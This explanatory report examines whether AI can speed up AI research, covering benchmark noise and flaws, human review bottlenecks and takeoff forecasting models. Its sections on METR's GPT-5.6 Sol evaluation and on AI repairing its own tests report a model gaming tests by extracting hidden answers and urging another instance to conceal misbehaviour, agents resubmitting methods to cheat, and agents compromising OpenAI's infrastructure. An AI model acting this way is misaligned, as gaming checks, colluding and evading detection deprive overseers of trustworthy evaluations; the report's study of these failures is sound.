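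The evidence is thinnest for sample efficiency, the ability to learn more from the same data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible in principle. But Davidson finds it unclear how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. Models learn far more efficiently from material in their prompt than from training data, though this still has large weaknesses. Davidson expects AI researchers to find a better learning algorithm by developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. Such algorithms do transfer well. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Reed replies that without a varied set of real problems, the AI researchers could not tell which algorithm was best.

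AI research includes some tasks that are easy to score and others that are not. AI can practise making programs faster without human help, because a timer can measure the result. It is much harder to score whether a research direction was worth six months.

### What it takes to detect a small gain

Evaluation decides which changes a laboratory keeps. Suppose a team tests a model with sparse attention and one without it on 500 tasks, and each solves about half. If n is the number of tasks and p the share solved, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of

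√(2p(1 − p)/n)

which is 3.2 percentage points here. Two equally good models would differ by more than six points about one time in 20.

The next table shows how many tasks a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, if the models solve about half of the tasks. The costs are based on $7.50 per attempt, which follows from Mechanize's figures for tokens and prices.

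| Real gain (percentage points) | Tasks for each model | Cost of testing both models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | $5,900 |
| 5 | 1,570 | $23,500 |
| 2 | 9,800 | $147,000 |
| 1 | 39,200 | $588,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as much testing. Teams can reduce the testing needed by giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task. However, two training runs of the same design also differ by chance, and only more training runs can average that out. Some measurements are much less noisy, such as the error in predicting ordinary text, which is averaged over a vast number of words. Small gains are hardest to detect on long, complicated tasks, where each attempt is expensive and good tasks are few.

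Evaluation becomes harder when AI agents can generate many ideas quickly. If they propose 1,000 changes that do nothing, a two-sided test at the 5% level will still show about 25 of them as improvements. To keep these out of the main training run, a laboratory must demand stronger evidence for each change, so faster coding creates more work for evaluation. Laboratories seem to value good tests. Speakers in an interview published by Mechanize say that laboratories pay more for each test case in an evaluation than for a training task.

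Results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, show how large the noise can be. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, but only four of the problems were the same both times. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of the problems in that set that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those that Epoch AI had kept private. Even this difference was not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

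### Benchmarks that wear out or break

A test distinguishes two models only if they fail some of its tasks for reasons that matter, and fast progress removes those failures. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of test tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By METR's February progress report, models had nearly exhausted the larger set. Replacing it means designing longer tasks, and it is expensive to measure how long people take to complete them. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

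As scores on a benchmark rise, a growing share of the remaining failures also comes from faults in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with hidden tests that check the model's solution. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the sound ones. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them were flawed. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

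That makes about 82 flawed problems. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so the apparent slowdown may have come more from the test than from the models. Memorization, however, inflated the scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

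OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The tests for those tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed or remembered requirements that the tasks did not state.

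FrontierMath had similar trouble, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. At the benchmark's release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. The 2026 review addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking broadly similar. This is reassuring for a laboratory that only wants to know which of two versions of a model is better, but the comparison still needs more tasks when some are broken. If 30% of the tasks are broken and no model can pass them, a ten-point gain on the sound tasks appears as a seven-point gain overall, and detecting it takes almost twice as many tasks.

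### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

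| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and running more attempts would not eliminate the difference. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that cheating shows the ability METR wants to measure. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

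METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The independent evaluator therefore depended partly on the developer's own tests. A laboratory knows more about its models than METR does, but its researchers face the same choice whenever a new version scores higher and also cheats more.

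### Can AI repair its own tests?

AI has already made benchmark audits much easier. For SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same 286 identified 249. OpenAI concludes that such faults are easier to find than they were a short time ago. In the FrontierMath review, AI-assisted checks had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems before human review was complete.

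The agents were weakest at finding tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They named this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, whereas it was the most common choice among the engineers for 9.4% of tasks. Lenient tests are especially harmful in training because they reward the model for work it has not done. The true number of broken tasks may be higher than the engineers found, since they reviewed only the tasks that the automatic filter had flagged.

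Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when one model both does the work and writes the test. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten, and an independent test catches nine out of ten of the resulting mistakes. One result in 100 is then wrong but passes. If the model also writes the test, repeats its misunderstanding in half of the tasks it misunderstood, and still catches nine out of ten mistakes in the other half, 5.5 results in 100 are wrong but pass. A second copy of the model may be no better as a grader, since copies tend to miss the same mistakes.

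A model may also undermine the tests used to evaluate it. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed these incidents, but would worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. If a laboratory let such models write and grade their own tests, scores could rise without the research making progress.

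Tests with an outside standard are safer. Epoch AI has introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026, so training data from before then cannot contain the answers. A company can also test models on its own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a report in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. An AI laboratory has plenty of real research to test models on, but when the work has no clear automatic score, experienced people still have to read the results and judge their quality.

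## Do human judgement, review and organisational decisions set the pace?

At AI laboratories, people still choose the research questions, approve important changes and decide when a large training run may start. These steps take few hours compared with coding, but other work often has to wait for them. The wait can shorten if AI learns to make these judgements, or if managers let more work proceed without a person's approval. Both have begun, with mixed results.

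### Six days on an open-ended question

Testing an AI's research judgement on published work is hard because the model may have read the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent worked on each question, and members of the team behind the original paper then graded the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

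One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for running the model, further credit for GPUs, and web access. Another AI agent reviewed their drafts, and they could also send the drafts to outside AI reviewing tools.

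The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other paper 1, a "strong reject". They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering well, repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

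The agents went wrong in choosing what to do next. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, without trying the two others on its list. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small, artificial tests. It had more than 100 hours left but wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

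The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults, so here extra AI labour did not make up for poor judgement.

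They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up was to blame. This agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. They are also co-authors of the evaluation, and a member of the team that designed it had co-written one of the original papers. Several team members disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer. However, neither verdict was close, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The test provides good evidence that these agents failed,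 but little evidence of how long such failures will last.

It is also unclear how much a frontier laboratory needs open-ended research. In Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that such research may not be essential to AI progress. They expect fast progress wherever success is easy to measure, such as in making an existing system more efficient.

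### When the agents have a score to improve

Agents powered by the same model did far better in a study from Anthropic's research programme, where they could measure their success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked them to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, checked its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

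Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This kept the agents from improving results on one benchmark while neglecting the rest. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

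For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting GPUs, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, about the number of human ideas submitted for each fault, would score only one. And the agents had little to beat on three of the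 seven faults, where no human idea scored above zero without damaging general abilities.

In a comparison that bears more directly on judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so human guidance on where to begin helped little on these tasks, where an agent could test a bad idea in half an hour and drop it.

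People still decided which faults mattered and which benchmarks represented them, but they made those choices once for each fault. The agents then ran about 150 experiments without asking again. Human judgement slows research much less when one decision covers so many experiments. The persona agent had no comparable score, only negative reviews of its work.

Much research resembles the persona question more than the benchmark task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that people and agents may both miss systematic errors in tasks that are hard to supervise, so a laboratory could be confident in a wrong result. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to such work. Even with fixed benchmarks, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

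OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own laboratory. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

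The system still often needs human direction. According to OpenAI's figures for January to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier identified the successes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The figure doesn't cover the multi-day tasks in the definition, but people intervened more often as tasks became more complex. OpenAI also says that its researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Agents write very little high-level planning, but this is weak evidence on its own because planning never took many words.

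### Who checks all the new code?

Review is a separate problem because it can delay sound work. The best figures come from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

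| | Before the AI target | April 2026 or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but some of this came from changes that affected everybody. He and colleagues' main estimate is that using AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Their other methods give both higher and lower estimates, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

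The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before, but approved about twice as many without comment.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much strict review would have limited output. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, so people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. If the company had kept the share at 39%, and reviewers had commented on no more than they actually did, the total could have grown only 1.7-fold. Relaxing the standard therefore let through almost twice as many pull requests.

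He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. But neither measure would reveal code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, or that nobody on the team understands.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to being merged, after allowing for their size. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. In either case, the extra work per change is small compared with the increase in the number of changes.

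### How much of the extra code reaches users?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks how far the gains from AI coding tools carry through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan's summary, developers using AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More apps reached the app stores, but total downloads did not rise to match.

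Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort (ρ = −3 in the CES function). Of the values for AI research discussed earlier, only the near-zero estimates based on near-frontier experiments are lower. If each kind of effort has a share of one half, 2.8 times as much AI-assisted work raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%. Under these assumptions, developers already have nearly all the benefit they can get until the human steps change.

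That ceiling doesn't apply directly to an AI laboratory. Apps need users, whose time for apps doesn't grow by 30% when developers release 30% more of them, but a laboratory can use an improvement to its own training software the same day. The developers also had little time to reorganise around agents that work alone, and substitution usually becomes easier as people adjust.

Other differences make AI research look harder than ordinary software. A company can reverse a faulty change to its website within minutes, but a subtle error in a training run may go unnoticed for weeks and waste all the computing power used since. An error in an experiment may produce a wrong result that leads the team to drop a good idea, without ever causing a crash or a complaint. Low rates of reversal in ordinary software are therefore little evidence that a laboratory can safely review its experiments less carefully.

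Evidence from closer to AI research shows a smaller decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces throughout the period, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for it.

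Human review was much less common for those the study calls fleet operators, falling from about 50% of their pull requests in early 2024 to under 30%. Reviewers therefore examined less of their work even before AI agents became common, but the rate fell further as automation increased. Public code is also only part of what AI developers write, and the code for the most advanced models is usually private. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, so laboratories face the same choice as the software company between slowing down and checking less.

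### Decisions that stopped the training

Approvals for large experiments are much harder to relax. A researcher can often start a small experiment alone, but a run that uses a large share of a laboratory's chips takes them away from other teams, so managers have to decide whose idea deserves them. Managers may also have to wait for security and safety staff to approve the run. If those staff are not satisfied, work can be paused, as it was at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

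OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that involved a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff made the training environments more secure and extended their monitoring.

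The largest planned run waited longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, 39 days after shutting down the training service. The delay was for new safety and security requirements to be put in place, not for chips or code. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued in the meantime, so the decision delayed the most ambitious work without stopping the whole laboratory.

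A second restriction limited how researchers could use the chips. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI then restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier laboratory committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

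In the following week, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs in that work, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The July shutdown had a larger effect, when reinforcement learning as a whole dropped sharply while teams adapted to the new environment.

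Progress can slow even while the chips stay busy, because researchers who move to another model may be running experiments they had considered less valuable. Still, a restriction on one model sets a laboratory back by less time than it lasts if the results from other models turn out to be useful later.

Delays of this kind matter more as research gets faster. Suppose a laboratory needs 52 weeks of research to reach the next dangerous level of capability, and then stops for five weeks of safety work. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but the safety work takes as long as before, the cycle shrinks from 57 weeks to 10.2. That is an overall speed-up of 5.6 times, with safety work taking up about half of the new cycle. AI could also speed up the safety work, much of which is engineering. It would help less with deciding how much evidence is enough, especially when the AI itself is under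 suspicion.

A company can also remove such a delay by changing its rules. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Safety approval therefore limits the pace only as far as managers or governments insist on it, which makes its effect harder to forecast than the time a chip needs to finish a calculation.

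### Does friction grow with automation?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects these human limits to keep AI progress closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing their successors, but he thinks each addition of agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste.

Lambert attributes much of the loss to the limits of human attention. A researcher who used to write code by hand gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. A person with 400 tasks and an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds per task to describe it, help when it went wrong and read the result.

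Company politics plays a smaller part in Lambert's argument. He thinks people will always compete for computing power and that research leaders will remain in charge of it. He calls this friction permanent but not substantial, so he doesn't claim that it alone will prevent a rapid acceleration.

Lambert also argues that agents are good at raising a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. The failures in the shadow evaluations support him on open-ended work, but the results on alignment faults count partly against him. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults at once in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that made one of the faults significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best version Sonnet 5 produced scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that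 Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Agents can therefore balance several goals, at least when people specify them in advance. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score on this same audit, which covered only those ten faults.

One reply to Lambert is that companies will delegate more as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose an agent completes a task that would take a person six hours, and a researcher spends an hour describing the task, stepping in and checking the result. However fast the agents work, that researcher can direct at most six hours' worth of work for each hour of their own. If better agents cut the supervision time to six minutes, the limit rises to 60 hours' worth. It also rises if tasks get longer while supervision takes the same time. On this account, researchers' attention limits the pace at any given moment, but the limit rises as AI improves.

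OpenAI's experience offers some evidence that automation has reduced friction between teams. The company reports that its researchers now give agents longer and higher-level tasks, and that the agents succeed at them more often. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has declined and one team has stopped holding them.

But companies may also delegate because they are short of time. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests outgrew the reviewers' capacity, and AI review overtook human review within months, although nobody had shown that the AI reviewers were as good as people. Such delegation raises output immediately, while the harm from any missed errors appears later. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest training run, so a company that has handed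 work to AI may take some of it back.

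## How do forecasting models represent the steps AI cannot yet do?

To predict how fast AI will improve once it does its own research, forecasters need a rule for how much a given amount of automation speeds up research. This section compares five simulation models: Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025), the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 (April 2025), its successor the AI Futures Model (December 2025), and a simpler model by Thomas Kwa (2026). Some represent the work AI can't do as a share of tasks, others as a scarce input or as a guess about the total speed-up, and this choice can move a predicted date by years.

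### The equation behind most of the models

Most of these models track software efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

growth rate of S = R · S^(−β)

Like Whitfill and Wu's equation, this model has an exponent, β, that sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, a laboratory whose software has become 100 times as efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. Economists call this kind of model a semi-endogenous growth model.

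Effective compute is S multiplied by the computing power used for training. It expresses a model's capability as the computing power needed to train an equally capable model with today's methods. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the research tasks, which raises R and completes a feedback loop.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) represents bottlenecks through its formula for R, which depends only on the computing power available for experiments. In this model, adding AI researchers cannot speed up progress unless the laboratory also adds chips. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics. By contrast, the timelines model published with AI 2027 counted only labour.

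### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson started from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI. Her forecast had hardware improving at a steady rate. Davidson instead made progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending. His model, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it, works as follows:

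1. Divide hardware and software research into many tasks.
2. Estimate how much effective compute must grow between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them.
3. Combine the share of tasks automated with the computing power for experiments and for running AI workers.
4. Use the growth equation to turn this research input into better software, which allows AI to automate more tasks.

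The work left to people is a share of tasks that eventually shrinks to zero. How long that takes depends on the gap in the second step. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, people remain necessary for four years after AI has automated the first 20% of tasks if the gap is 10,000-fold, or two years if it is 100-fold. Both periods would be shorter if growth accelerated along the way.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI, an AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating these inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the forecast moved by about a decade without any change in how the model represents bottlenecks, a correct date would be weak evidence that it represents them correctly.

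Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips, hardware research and software research. Investment raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more of the economy's labour. Output then grows and the planner has more to invest, so automation speeds up AI research partly by funding more of it.

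GATE represents the tasks AI cannot yet do as a share of all labour tasks in the economy, and does not separately list the steps inside a laboratory. Users can change how well AI's work substitutes for people's and how much effective compute full automation requires. They can also choose whether workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce.

GATE models hardware in more detail. It includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly than slowly. Hardware efficiency has an upper limit, and energy supply and waste heat can also constrain growth. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

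Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data. GATE also reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, although some improvements may help much more at large scale than at small scale. Its list of tasks is fixed, so automation never creates new work for people, which rules out the "expanding pie" that participants in CSET's workshop described. The planner makes every investment decision for the whole economy at once, so the model includes no delays for review or approval.

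### AI 2027's speed-up factors

AI 2027's takeoff forecast has no formula for the steps AI cannot yet do. For each stage between two milestones, the forecasters guessed how long people would need to complete it without AI's help and with no growth in training compute. They then guessed how much AI would speed up progress at the start and end of the stage, and a simulation filled in the values between.

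The first milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 of these AIs for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. AI 2027 estimates that this would make coding tasks about 100 times as fast, but AI research progress only 5 times as fast. The second figure is lower because it includes a discount, based on judgement, for the steps that remain slow.

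Under Amdahl's law, making coding 100 times faster speeds up AI research fivefold only if coding originally took 81% of the time. AI 2027 doesn't claim that it did. It also counts other benefits, such as greater flexibility in choosing projects, so its estimate of a fivefold speed-up depends on how much a laboratory gains from reorganising its work around fast coders.

*AI 2027* based its estimate of a 25-fold speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios. Estimates for weaker AI were much lower. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists speed-ups of 1.03 to 1.3 times for the AI of early 2025, and 1.05 to 1.6 times for AI that had mastered RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks.

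The next table shows the forecast recalculated with its central estimates, assuming the speed-up rises by a constant percentage as the work proceeds. The last two columns show what would happen if a bottleneck stopped the speed-up at 25x or 5x.

| Stage | People alone | AI 2027's speed-up | Time with that speed-up | Speed-up stops at 25 | Speed-up stops at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
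| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months | 9 months | 4 years |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months | 4 years | 19 years |
| Total | 118 years | | 10 months | 5 years | 24 years |

AI 2027's simulation gives a median takeoff time of about a year. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25, which would still be very large by historical standards, the takeoff would take about six times as long as in the uncapped calculation. The one-year forecast therefore depends on the speed-up continuing to rise after AI has overtaken every human researcher.

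The estimates of how long people would need are very uncertain too. For the last stage, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. For the first stage, the forecasters gave a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, a 55% chance that the laboratory would need new training environments for the missing skills, and a 30% chance that it would face an unsolved scientific problem. The estimated time therefore includes data work, although data work has no speed-up of its own. FutureSearch's aggregate of four forecasts put the median for the first stage at 0.55 years, compared with AI 2027's 0.3.

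Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require. A laboratory could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Multiplied together, these gains make 2,500, but each would be a remarkable achievement. A single guessed factor is hard to assess because two forecasters could agree on 2,500 while disagreeing completely about which of these gains are possible.

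### How the AI Futures Model combines coding, computing power and judgement

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the guessed speed-ups with a chain of formulas. The formulas separate coding from research judgement, which the project calls research taste, and from the computing power used for experiments.

The model starts with a long list of coding tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of them, and the model assigns people and AI workers to the tasks where they are most useful. It combines the results with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function with ρ = −2. It then applies a parallelisation penalty of about λ = 0.5, which takes the square root of total coding labour.

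Another CES function combines coding with computing power:

experiment throughput = (a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the square root of coding labour. C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because doubling the chips less than doubles what researchers learn. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes the two inputs slight complements.

Research judgement multiplies the throughput:

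research effort = research judgement × experiment throughput

The model gives the median human researcher a judgement of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile 3.7, so the better researcher learns 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. AI replaces the people whose judgement it exceeds, and the model uses the average judgement of those who remain. Research effort enters the growth equation as R.

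### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory's coding labour, L, and its experiment compute both equal 1 today. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that coding uplift reaches 32 in the median case at the Automated Coder milestone, when a company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for coding. If we treat this uplift as having 32 times as many programmers, L rises to the square root of 32, or about 5.7.

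The calculation also needs a value for a, which determines how much progress unlimited coding labour could produce. The forecasters' 90% interval for this ceiling runs from about 2 to 201. The example uses the geometric midpoint, 20, which makes a = 0.63. With C = 1,

experiment throughput = (0.63 + 0.37 × 5.7^(−0.155))^(1/−0.155) = 1.8

The laboratory has 32 times as much coding labour but completes only 1.8 times as much useful experimentation.

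If AI also matches the best human researcher's judgement, judgement rises from today's average of about 1.1 to 3.7. Today's average is slightly above the median because a few researchers are much better than the rest. The increase multiplies research effort by 3.4, so the combined gain is 1.8 × 3.4, or 6.1. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of coding labour and computing power.

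| Coding labour | Experiment compute | Experiment throughput | Research effort with the best human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | As today | 1 | 3.4 |
| 32 times | Half | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 32 times | As today | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| 32 times | Twice | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 times | As today | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | As today | 20 | 68 |

In the model, a laboratory with 32 times its original coding labour gains as much from doubling its experiment compute as from raising its coding labour to about 260 times the original level. Better judgement helps more than either. The model assumes that judgement multiplies the whole result, so a shortage of chips reduces the gain from more coding labour but doesn't limit the gain from choosing better experiments. This assumption favours rapid progress, although the model also includes an eventual limit on judgement.

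The figures are illustrative. If the uplift of 32 means that programmers work 32 times as fast, throughput rises to 2.9 instead of 1.8. An AI that automates coding would also have some research judgement, which would raise the total speed-up at that milestone. Even so, coding alone contributes much less here than the fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 assigned to the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone.

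When AI automates coding, the ceiling matters less than its wide interval suggests. The 32-fold increase in coding labour would raise throughput by a factor of 1.2 if unlimited coding labour could only double progress, and by a factor of 2.5 if the ceiling were 201. The ceiling would matter more later if coding labour kept growing.

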